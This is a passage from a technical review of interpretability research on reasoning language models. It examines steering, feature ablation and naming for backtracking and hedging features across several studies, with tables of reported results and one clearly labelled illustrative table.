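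The point at which steering starts also matters. Goodfire found that steering the full DeepSeek-R1 from the first token of its reasoning failed, and that steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of the model's English traces begin with "Okay,", and the company suspects that such openings were so common in the training traces that the model treats them as part of the prompt. Steering too early could therefore lead researchers to reject a correct name. Goodfire has released two autoencoders for the model in *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics, so groups that can run a model of this size can check such results.

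Published steering strengths are hard to compare because each group measures them differently. Venhoff and colleagues rescale every direction to the average length of the activations at its layer. Galichin and colleagues add multiples of a feature's maximum strength, and found that one to three times the maximum was workable. Troitskii and colleagues scale the direction to the length of the current activation, so a strength of 1.5 adds a vector one and a half times as long as the activation. If that vector is perpendicular to the activation, it turns the activation by 56 degrees and accounts for 69% of its new squared length. Changes that large can break the text. A test that uses only small changes can miss an effect, since Ward and colleagues' direction worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. A good test therefore covers a range of strengths, positive and negative.

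### What to measure, and against what

Counting cue words is the weakest measure of success, and a judge whose instructions don't list those words is better. The best evidence would be that the model revises its answer more often. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* counts lasting changes in the leading answer. Researchers could do something similar for an ordinary reasoning model by stopping the trace after each sentence, forcing an answer, and recording when the answer changes for good.

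Accuracy is a poor substitute for a direct measure of backtracking, because a model that drops a correct answer for a wrong one has still backtracked, and accuracy can improve for many reasons. In the latent reasoning model, runs that backtracked were 34% more accurate than runs that did not, but nearly half of the reversals ended on a wrong answer. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) notes that earlier work improved accuracy by steering along directions for reflection, but did not establish that models have a direction for correctness that could reliably guide them to the right solution.

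Steering results also need a comparison with other changes of similar size. Ward and colleagues compared their direction with five alternatives: adding the model's average activation, adding random noise, amplifying the activation itself, and steering with directions computed from deduction sentences and from sentences that set up the problem. The backtracking direction produced far more cue words than any of these. But noise alone noticeably raised the share of "wait" in the output, and the researchers observed informally that the text stayed coherent.

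Noise may have this effect because a disturbed model sometimes detects errors in its own text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied 146 episodes in which Meta's Llama-3.3-70B drifted off topic and then recovered, with phrases such as "Wait, that's not right". One group of features, which the researchers associate with self-correction, was active throughout the off-topic text and began to fade before the correction started. Another group, found by searching for terms such as "self-correct", "apologize" and "mistake", stayed weakly active during the off-topic text and peaked shortly after the correction began. The researchers call these backtracking features, but their late peak could also be a response to the words of the correction.

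Goodfire saw something similar in DeepSeek-R1. When the company steered certain features too strongly, the model returned to its original behaviour, and the text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. For example, a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened the model's reasoning about the meaning of life, but stopped doing so when steered too strongly. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that the model implicitly recognizes a confused internal state and corrects course. If so, steering along almost any direction could cause real backtracking as the model recovers from the disturbance. The natural control is a random vector of equal size.

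The experiment needs a separate control for the cue word. Researchers can raise the model's score for "wait" directly, without changing the activations, until the word appears as often as it does under steering. They can also steer while preventing the model from writing cue words. The table uses invented numbers, for 100 traces per condition, to show what a convincing result might look like.

| Condition | "Wait" per trace | Traces with a lasting change of answer | Coherent traces |
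|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 20 | 98 |
| Random direction of equal size | 8 | 21 | 95 |
| "Wait" made more likely | 15 | 23 | 94 |
| Candidate direction | 15 | 38 | 93 |
| Candidate direction, cue words banned | 0 | 34 | 92 |

The third and fourth rows matter most because "wait" is equally common in both, but the model revises its answer in 15 more traces when steered along the candidate direction. With 100 traces in each condition, that difference has a standard error of about 6. If the fourth row had shown 23 traces with revisions instead of 38, the results would only have supported the name "promotes 'wait'". The last row shows that most of the extra revisions remain without the words, and the coherence column rules out incoherent text as the reason the answers change.

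Even this result would not show which of several related names is right. Cheng and colleagues found that a direction built from a model's stated confidence changes the probability of a backtracking word about as much as one built for backtracking. A test of the name should therefore also measure hedging and other related behaviours, to see which behaviour the direction changes most.

### Steering vectors for reasoning behaviours

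None of the backtracking studies uses all of these controls. Venhoff and colleagues (2025), whose work several of the others build on, tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they had learned to reason by imitating its traces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, including verbal logic, spatial reasoning and lateral thinking, and the models answered in at most 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o then split the traces into passages and gave each passage one of six labels. Its instructions defined backtracking as a decision to change approach.

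The researchers computed each direction by subtracting the average activation over the whole dataset, where a standard difference in means would subtract the average over passages without the behaviour. This makes little difference. If a share $q$ of the data shows the behaviour, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages with and without it, then

$$\mu_+ - \bigl(q\mu_+ + (1-q)\mu_-\bigr) = (1-q)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

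The result points the same way as the standard difference and is only shorter, and rescaling the direction removes that discrepancy.

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction raised the share of tokens that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it lowered the share. Directions for expressing uncertainty and testing examples behaved the same way. The uncertainty and backtracking directions were moderately similar, which the researchers attribute to models often expressing doubt before they change approach.

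The main weakness is that GPT-4o both chose the passages that defined each direction and judged the steered text. In the paper's annotated example, the reasoning model is solving a riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map). GPT-4o labelled a sentence that begins "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" as backtracking. It labelled the previous sentence, "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings, but that doesn't fit perfectly", as testing an example, although the reasoning model drops an idea there. If GPT-4o often does this, the direction will come largely from passages with "wait", and GPT-4o will then count the extra "wait" sentences as success. The researchers acknowledge that the labels contain false positives and false negatives.

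The study therefore shows that changing a single direction can make a certain kind of passage appear more often or less often in three models. Ward and colleagues' baselines make it unlikely that just any change of similar size would have had the same effect. Neither study measured whether the steered models changed their answers more often.

### Removing a feature

To ablate a feature with strength $f_i$ and direction $v_i$, researchers subtract its contribution:

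$$a' = a - f_i v_i$$

This leaves everything else in the activation alone, including the part the autoencoder failed to capture. Some researchers instead set $f_i$ to zero and pass on the autoencoder's rebuilt activation. That also discards whatever the autoencoder missed, so the comparison run has to use the rebuilt activation too. For a difference-in-means direction, researchers can remove the activation's component along it. If that component is normally between 4 and 6 on every kind of text, setting it to zero produces an activation that never occurs in practice, and replacing it with its average is safer.

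If the name "backtracking" is right, ablating the feature should make the model revise its reasoning less often, however it words the revisions, and leave its arithmetic and formatting intact. Finding no effect doesn't refute the name, because other features may produce the same behavior.

Testing every feature in a large dictionary this way is slow. Troitskii and colleagues had 32,768 features from a crosscoder trained on layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, and 620 stretches of trace that ended just before a "wait". Separate ablations would have taken over 20 million runs, so they estimated the effects with a version of attribution patching:

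$$m_i \approx f_i \,\bigl(v_i \cdot \nabla_a M\bigr)$$

Here $M$ is the total probability of "wait" in its various spellings as the next word. If a feature has strength 5, and moving the activation one unit along its direction raises this probability by 0.04, the estimated contribution is 0.20. This assumes that the probability changes linearly with the activation. A slope of 0.08 would give an estimate of 0.40, which is impossible if the probability was only 0.30 to begin with.

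The ranking covers only the last token before "wait". It would miss a feature that acts a sentence earlier, as Ward and colleagues' direction seems to, unless the feature was still active at that token.

### The features that raise and lower "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues kept the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. They then steered with each feature at ten strengths, five positive and five negative, which produced 1,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. All of them came from one prompt, a request for three prime numbers that add up to 100.

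The promoting features mostly had their top activations on "wait" and "But". Inserting them into an unrelated prompt, in which the model had to continue a pattern of repeated words, also made "Wait" a likely next word. Amplifying many of them produced the "WaitWait" outputs. On average, amplification also slightly delayed the first "wait", when it should have made it appear earlier. The researchers attributed this to oversteering. These results don't support naming the features "backtracking".

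Some of the suppressing features had their top activations where a trace ends, such as feature 1565 on the final full stop and feature 32252 on the final answer to mathematical problems. Amplifying others made the model go back to its initial approach, recall irrelevant facts or repeat that it didn't know. For a few features, steering one way made the model wrap up its answer, and steering the other way made it keep reasoning.

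The variety probably comes from the way the ranking works. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so anything that makes another word more likely makes "wait" less likely. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 50%, "So" 20%, "Therefore" 15% and "Let" 15%. A feature that doubles the weight of "So" lowers "Wait" to about 42%, and one that doubles the weight of "Therefore" lowers it to about 43%. The list of suppressing features therefore includes features for whatever the model might do instead of writing "wait", such as concluding, starting again or stating a fact. The list of promoting features is bound to contain those that produce the word.

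Amplifying a suppressing feature doesn't always prevent "Wait". Three published continuations at a strength of 1.25 open with the word, and at least two come from suppressing features. The ranking describes the effect of small changes at a feature's normal strength, and a steering vector longer than the activation itself can have a different effect.

The researchers also tested four features on 100 mathematics problems, sampled from those in MATH-500 on which the unsteered model had used "wait". The unsteered model had answered 81 of them correctly. Steering throughout the answer damaged the text, so they steered only the first 100 tokens. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated from 1 to 100 how well the steered text matched the behaviour that the feature was supposed to cause.

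| Feature | Effect on "wait" in the ranking | Accuracy | Median change in length | Match with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Lowers it | 84% | +429 tokens (+28%) | 83 |
| 744 | Lowers it | 81% | +473 tokens (+39%) | 58 |
| 25929 | Lowers it | 79% | +310 tokens (+21%) | 31 |
| 31748 | Raises it | 61% | +526 tokens (+45%) | 36 |

With 100 problems, an accuracy near 81% has a standard error of about 4 points, so only the fall to 61% is clearly real. All four features lengthened the answers by a fifth or more, including the three that lower the probability of "wait", so length is weak evidence of what any of them does. The match scores vary widely, and the researchers think the judge rated too low. Their description of feature 188 has the best support here, but nobody counted revisions, and the list of behaviours came from a single prompt.

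### Suppressing the most active features

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* how ablation can mislead. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another distilled model, with a dictionary of 65,536 features at layer 13. They compared normal traces with answers the model gave without written reasoning. They chose the three features with the largest total activation during reasoning on easy competition problems, and suppressed each one by 10% to 100% while the model wrote its trace.

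The table gives the reported changes. The cue words in the first row include "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "let me". LaTeX is the code the model uses to write formulas. The fourth row shows how often the model still gave its final answer in the required box.

| Measure | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue words per 1,000 tokens | +34.17 | −19.38 | −4.33 |
| Words of uncertainty per 1,000 tokens | +9.25 | −4.16 | −0.99 |
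| LaTeX formulas per 1,000 tokens | −40.28 | −35.22 | −29.54 |
| Boxed answers kept | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Variety of words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Feature 4416 is the most relevant to backtracking. The researchers describe it as a reasoning monitor that tracks exploration and self-correction, because the passages that activate it most strongly include "Wait, let's see" and a remark that an approach isn't working. But some of these passages are plain calculation. Suppressing the feature made cue words rarer, which seems to support the researchers' description.

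The other rows undermine this reading. The output became 5.1 times as long, the formulas largely disappeared, and only a tenth of the boxed answers remained. The rate of cue words fell, but at that length their total number would have risen if the normal rate was above about 24 per 1,000 tokens. It is also unclear whether the model revised its answers less often.

Suppressing feature 28634 had the opposite effect on cue words. The researchers interpret this as the model compensating for the disruption by writing more of the phrases that accompany thought. They also describe the output as repetitive, so the model may have become stuck repeating such phrases. Their evidence for repetition is a 63% drop in the ratio of different words to all words. That ratio falls as any text gets longer, so part of the drop probably comes from length alone.

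Cheng, Lu and colleagues conclude from the loss of formatting that reasoning and formal structure depend on overlapping features. That may be true, but the way they picked the features suggests a simpler explanation. A feature with a very large total activation is strongly active across much of the trace, so removing it may damage the model's writing in general. The boxed answer comes at the end, so a model that keeps repeating itself may never reach it. A useful control would suppress features with equally large total activation and no connection to cue words. If the formulas and boxes disappeared again, the damage would not be specific to reasoning features.

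### New features or old ones

Intervention studies have also tried to determine whether training a model to reason creates backtracking features or uses what the base model already has. Several results point to new features. Galichin and colleagues found almost none of their 46 named features in the base model, but up to 60% when they used both the reasoning model and reasoning traces. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) used a crosscoder and found directions unique to distilled models that could steer a model towards overthinking or more incisive reasoning. None of Troitskii and colleagues' 50 promoting features belonged only to the base model, although they warn that crosscoders separate base, shared and new features imperfectly.

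Other results suggest that reasoning models reuse representations from their base models. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that pretrained models reflect on their own work in about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500, and that their activations distinguish reflective passages from others. Ward and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces through its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a backtracking direction from the base model's activations. Adding this direction to the reasoning model induced backtracking about as well as adding one computed from the reasoning model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for typical random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

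Ward and colleagues and Galichin and colleagues studied the same pair of models, so their results seem to conflict. Some of the conflict may come from the threshold for calling two directions the same. Galichin and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which they acknowledge may miss features whose directions rotate during training. The two directions Ward and colleagues compared would have passed only narrowly. The stage comparison would count a base-model direction with a similarity of 0.65 as absent. Steering with it would still move the activation 65% as far along the reasoning model's direction as adding that direction itself, which may be enough to change behaviour.

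Autoencoder training could also contribute, because the dictionary may lack a separate feature for the run-up to a backtrack even if the base model represents it. A difference in means avoids this problem because researchers compute it from labelled examples. But the base model was run on text in which the reasoning model was about to backtrack, so the base-model direction may reflect something about the preceding sentence that often comes before a backtrack, such as the failure of an approach.

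The two studies may also have found different parts of the same process. Ward and colleagues' direction comes from layer 10 and from tokens well before the cue word, while Galichin and colleagues selected layer 19 features that are active around cue words. Perhaps the base model already represented when a change of approach is needed, and training added the features that make the model write "wait" in response.

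Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested reuse more directly by trying to make base models perform like reasoning models. They first trained autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features on the average activation of each sentence in a reasoning model's traces. Each feature became a category of reasoning, which a language model named after reading the 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random ones. For one model, 14 of 15 categories matched a label written by a person. When the researchers retrained that autoencoder five times, 93.3% of its features reappeared, compared with roughly 30% in earlier work on large dictionaries.

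They then fed the reasoning model's traces to the base model and found the places where the two models predicted different next words. For each category, they trained one vector that, added to the base model's activations, would make it predict the reasoning model's word. In the final test, the base model wrote the answer. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen another word, the autoencoder picked a category and the researchers added its vector. They measured the share of the gap in accuracy that this hybrid closed:

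$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

The four models trained by reinforcement learning recovered an average of 76% over three sets of mathematics problems. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, though this figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Without it, the four distilled models average about 8%. The table gives results for some of the pairs.

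| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | School mathematics | MATH-500 | Further competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |

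The last three rows share a base model, so differences between base models cannot explain the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones by training it to imitate another model. They also say their method may be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

This study has the best controls of those discussed here, and they show that both the vectors and their timing matter. On two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing a category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions failed in the small model and recovered 28% in the large one.

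However, the reasoning model determines where the hybrid intervenes and which category it uses, so the base model isn't reasoning alone. The hybrids for models trained by reinforcement learning needed intervention on 5% to 12% of tokens. The main results measure accuracy on whole problems, so they don't show that any single vector makes a base model revise its answers.

Ward and colleagues and Galichin and colleagues both studied the Llama pair in the first row, whose hybrid recovered essentially nothing. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that neither of their directions makes the base model backtrack. In this pair, distillation seems to have added the ability to act on a signal that the base model already had. The same may not be true of models trained by reward, many of which improve without ever adopting the word "wait".

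Ward and colleagues conjecture that their direction represents a more abstract concept, which the base model and the distilled reasoning model use differently. If so, "backtracking" would be the wrong name in the base model, and in the reasoning model it would describe an effect of the direction without identifying what the direction represents. A label such as "increases backtracking when added to the distilled model" is clumsier, but the evidence supports it.

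## Hedging: doubtful wording and the model's own uncertainty

A feature that fires on "The least common multiple is probably 24" could be tracking the doubtful wording, the model's own uncertainty about the answer, or the chance that the answer is wrong. Suppose 24 is wrong, but when researchers stop the trace just before this sentence and let the model continue 20 times, 19 of the continuations give 24. The model is then almost sure of its answer, so a feature for its uncertainty should not fire, while features for doubtful wording and for errors both should. On "I think 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024", the feature for doubtful wording should fire and the feature for errors should not, because the answer is right.

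Researchers use the word "uncertainty" for all three. Galichin and colleagues named feature 61104 "uncertainty" after reading the passages it fires on, but a reader can't tell from those passages how sure the model was.

### What doubtful wording reveals

Hedges are a poor guide to errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedged answer was wrong 64.0% of the time and an unhedged one 40.2%.

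| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 110 | 334 |
| Right | 62 | 494 |

A feature that detected hedges perfectly would therefore miss three quarters of the errors, and its AUROC as an error detector would be about 0.57. Hedging was also a poor sign that the models were guessing. Some questions left out what they referred to, so the models had to guess, but they hedged wrong answers to these questions about as often as wrong answers to complete ones.

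The evidence from reasoning traces is mixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. Backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the predicted answer shifted a lot, so they seem to accompany real changes in the model's answer. But in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), "wait" and "but" were among the most common sentence-opening markers both before and after the model had settled on its answer. The findings are compatible, because a response in which the model's answer changes once can contain many later uses of "wait". "Wait" may therefore help identify uncertain responses without showing where in them the model was uncertain.

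Models also differ in how they express doubt. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) therefore builds a separate list of hedging words for each model from that model's traces. A feature search based on one fixed list could miss hedges a particular model prefers.

### A direction for doubtful wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define doubtful wording by its effect on a listener. If $P$ is a claim, $U$ the words used and $C$ the context, then

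$$\text{verbal uncertainty} = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

"Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves a listener less convinced than "Bournemouth" does, so it scores higher for doubtful wording. A judge model assigned these scores. The researchers measured the tested model's own uncertainty separately. They sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how evenly the answers were spread over the groups.

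They then computed the difference in mean activations, at the last token of the question, between the questions the model had answered with the most doubtful wording and those it had answered with the least. Adding this direction made the wording of three models' answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made the wording less doubtful. A direction computed from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

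Before any steering, doubtful wording was only loosely related to the model's own uncertainty. Across four models and three sets of questions, their correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.71. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it averaged 0.34, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

Ji and colleagues used the direction to make the model hedge when its sampled answers disagreed but its wording was confident. On one set of questions, this cut confident wrong answers from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random vectors of comparable size cut them only to 35.2%. Refusals also rose from 9.1% to 19.6% of questions. The direction controls how committal an answer is, from a plain statement through a hedge to a refusal, so "hedging" is slightly too narrow a name for it. Because the direction is taken from the end of the question, it may also partly reflect how obscure the question is.

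### Twenty features for "might"

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) looked for individual features behind hedged wording by giving Qwen3-4B short stories about hidden objects. If a pencil is in one of three boxes and the story rules out two, the model should say that it *is* in the third, but if the story rules out only one, the model should say that it *might* be in either of the others. From a set of transcoders, they picked 20 features that were more active on stories that left the location open and that pushed the model towards "might" and "could".

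Suppressing these features on open stories that the model had handled correctly reduced the share of suitably uncertain answers from 99% to 0%, while suppressing random features changed nothing. A second experiment amplified the same features on open stories where the model had been wrongly certain, using three ways of expressing uncertainty.

| Way of expressing uncertainty | Wrongly certain answers | Corrected by amplifying the features |
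|---|---|---|
| "Might" or "could" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The researchers chose the features because they promote "might" and "could", so the first row is expected. The second row is better evidence that the features represent more than those two words. The failure with scores may only be a ceiling effect, because the model already gave the top score an average probability of 0.95 in these cases.

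Even so, "open possibility" fits the evidence better than "the model's uncertainty", which would be the wrong name. A model can be completely sure that the pencil might be in the blue box, because the story leaves the question open. These sentences resemble "The die may land on any number from 1 to 6", which the working definition counts as a look-alike for hedging. The study also covered only one small model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

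### Asking for confidence after each proposed answer

Cheng and colleagues (November 2026) studied confidence inside reasoning traces, using the same three 32-billion-parameter models and proposed answers as in their count of distinct answers. After each proposal, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the probability of each digit as the next token. The stated confidence is the average digit, weighted by probability:

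$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\;p(d)$$

If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.6, 9 a probability of 0.3 and 4 a probability of 0.1, the stated confidence is 7.9. For each set of questions, they split the proposals at the median and computed

$$v_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q)$$

where $M^+$ and $M^-$ are 100 proposals with high and 100 with low stated confidence, and $h$ is the activation at the last token of the added sentence. For comparison they built a commitment direction, the average activation at the last proposal in a trace minus the average at earlier ones.

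They tested both directions on 500 held-out proposals by adding or subtracting a vector with the same length as the average activation at a single token. The table shows the resulting changes in the probability that the next word is one of their seven cue words, in percentage points, and in stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 9.

| Model | Direction | Cue word, direction added | Cue word, direction subtracted | Confidence, direction added | Confidence, direction subtracted |
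|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | −22.4 | +36.1 | +1.2 | −3.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | −29.8 | +25.8 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | −22.2 | +42.3 | +1.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | −24.2 | +39.9 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | −34.1 | +40.3 | +0.9 | −5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | −38.2 | +43.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

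The confidence direction changes the probability of a cue word about as much as the commitment direction does, although it was not fitted to cue words. The commitment direction barely changes stated confidence. When the directions are added, the gap between their effects on stated confidence looks smaller than it is, because proposals that already score 8 or 9 have little room to increase.

These are the best results from five fits per direction, one for each question set, so typical effects are smaller. In Olmo 3, for instance, the confidence direction fitted on graduate-level science questions moved the cue-word probability by only 11 to 12 points either way. The seven cue words also include "maybe", "but" and "alternatively", so the measure mixes hedging and contrast with backtracking.

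The two directions have the same effect even though they are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. This is possible because perpendicular directions can influence the same output. For example, if an output is the sum of two numbers in the activation, adding 1 to either number raises it equally, and the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of zero. The researchers took the directions at different tokens, which could also reduce the similarity.

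The confidence and commitment directions also differ in the words they would directly promote. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction points towards "flawless" and "perfected" and away from "questionable". The commitment direction points towards the marker that ends the reasoning and away from words such as "However" and "But". The commitment direction may therefore act mainly on the next word, while the confidence direction seems to act on something broader.

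Cheng and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the direction encodes position in the trace, since later proposals tend to have higher stated confidence. Balancing the two groups by position removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the effect on cue words. The second was that the direction encodes only the probability of a cue word, so they fitted a new direction to that probability. The new direction changed cue words more than any other direction but had little effect on stated confidence.

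### Effects on length, accuracy and wording

Steering from an earlier proposal through the rest of the trace had larger effects. Adding the confidence direction at each model's best strength shortened the remaining text by an average of 1,323 tokens and 4.2 proposals. Subtracting it lengthened the text by 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed little, partly because the researchers chose the strengths to keep it stable.

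Weak steering from the start of the answer also shortened the text but slightly reduced accuracy. Starting to steer only after the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy but shortened the text only about half as much.

| Model | Length, steered from the start | Accuracy, steered from the start | Length, steered after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, steered after 5,000 tokens |
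|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

The loss was larger on hard problems. Olmo 3 fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on AIME 2026, perhaps because extra confidence early on discourages useful corrections.

Cheng and colleagues compared the effects of wording and internal confidence. They took earlier proposals that were followed by a cue word and replaced each with a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is 12". In Qwen 3, this barely changed the probability of a cue word (+0.9 points), whereas adding the confidence direction at full strength lowered it by 70.3 points. At final proposals, where the model was about to stop, a hedged replacement raised the probability by 31.6 points and a neutral one by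 9.5. So doubtful wording can prompt the model to reconsider, but confident wording does little to prevent it. The confidence direction also affects wording. When the researchers subtracted it and had the models rewrite their proposals, the new versions sounded less sure or gave way to re-checking, though the researchers report only examples, not a count of hedges.

It is less clear that the "confidence" direction tracks confidence. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, activations lie further along the direction at the proposal where the model stops (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64). In the distilled model the correlation is zero, although steering works there too.

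### Confidence and the chance of error

A model's stated confidence may reflect whether it will commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give a user the answer or say "I don't know". Four models each answered two sets of questions without written reasoning. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, confidence on a labelled scale predicted this decision clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers predicted both about equally well, and separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. In the activations of Google's Gemma models, the directions for the later decision and for the answer's correctness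 were nearly perpendicular.

This suggests another name for Cheng and colleagues' direction, "readiness to stand by an answer", which would also explain why it changes backtracking. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), models represent confidence while they are answering, before anyone asks for a rating. The added sentence probably expresses confidence that the model had already represented.

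*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares a model's stated confidence with its chance of error, estimated by having the model answer each question 50 times. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted the share of correct answers and another predicted stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer. This is some evidence of two separate signals, but perpendicular probes can still give related readings. For example, if the activations are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), probes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical readings.

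They also compared the difference-in-means directions for high confidence and high accuracy, and found that their similarity depended on the task. It reached +0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and gave a rating in the same answer. Reasoning traces are closer to the second case, so a confidence direction taken from a trace may point away from the accuracy direction.

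### Sorting features by uncertainty and by error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, separated the two at the level of single features. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. For each question they recorded whether the answer was right and how evenly the model had spread its probability over the four options, measured by entropy:

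$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 1.39 if all four options are equally likely and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. Uncertainty features were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones. Incorrectness features were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. Features that passed both tests were called confounded. Llama had 700 uncertainty features, 255 incorrectness features and 102 confounded features.

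| Features | Effect of suppressing them in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The worst single feature lowered accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Incorrectness | Average change in accuracy of −0.03 points per feature |
| Confounded (55 selected, suppressed together) | Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%, and entropy fell from 0.82 to 0.21 |

Results for Gemma were similar, with a largest drop of 8.7 points for an uncertainty feature. These drops show that some of the features matter for answering, but not that they represent doubt. The feature with the largest drop in Llama is at the last layer, where a feature can act directly on the probabilities of the four options. The entropy is calculated from those probabilities, so such a feature could pass the uncertainty test just by helping to produce the answer.

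The incorrectness features may include many false positives. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, and only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label when the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead. A feature that differs between right and wrong answers only by chance would have no effect when suppressed.

The last row is the clearest evidence that the model's uncertainty is distinct from its errors. Suppressing 55 features made the model far more certain but only about one point more accurate, and suppressing random features changed almost nothing. The study did not test hedged wording, because the models answered with a single letter.

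### What the label "hedging" may claim

Doubtful wording and internal uncertainty probably share part of their representation, but the evidence is against a single direction representing both. Features that produce "might" also produce "I don't know", and a direction fitted to stated confidence seems to change how firmly a model words its answers. However, Ji and colleagues found only a loose correlation between a model's wording and how much its sampled answers vary. None of these studies compares directions for hedged wording, variation in answers and error at the same tokens in one reasoning model.

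Top activations full of "probably" and "I think" support the label "doubtful words". The label "hedging" also requires the feature to fire on doubt expressed in other ways, and not to fire when the same words describe chance, as in the roll of a die. The label "promotes hedging" is justified if amplifying the feature makes the model hedge more, as counted by a judge that doesn't use a word list. None of this evidence supports the label "the model is uncertain", which needs a measurement of the model's uncertainty that doesn't depend on its wording.

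Three comparisons can separate the readings, each using pairs of claims that differ in only one respect. Researchers estimate the model's uncertainty by sampling 20 continuations from just before each claim, as in the opening example, and then compare the feature's strength within each pair.

| What differs | Example pair | Name supported if the strength differs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The least common multiple is 24" and "The least common multiple is probably 24", after the same text | Doubtful wording |
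| Agreement among the continuations | Two plain, correct claims, one with 19 of 20 continuations agreeing and one with 11 | The model's uncertainty |
| Correctness | Two plain claims with 19 of 20 continuations agreeing, one right and one wrong | Error |

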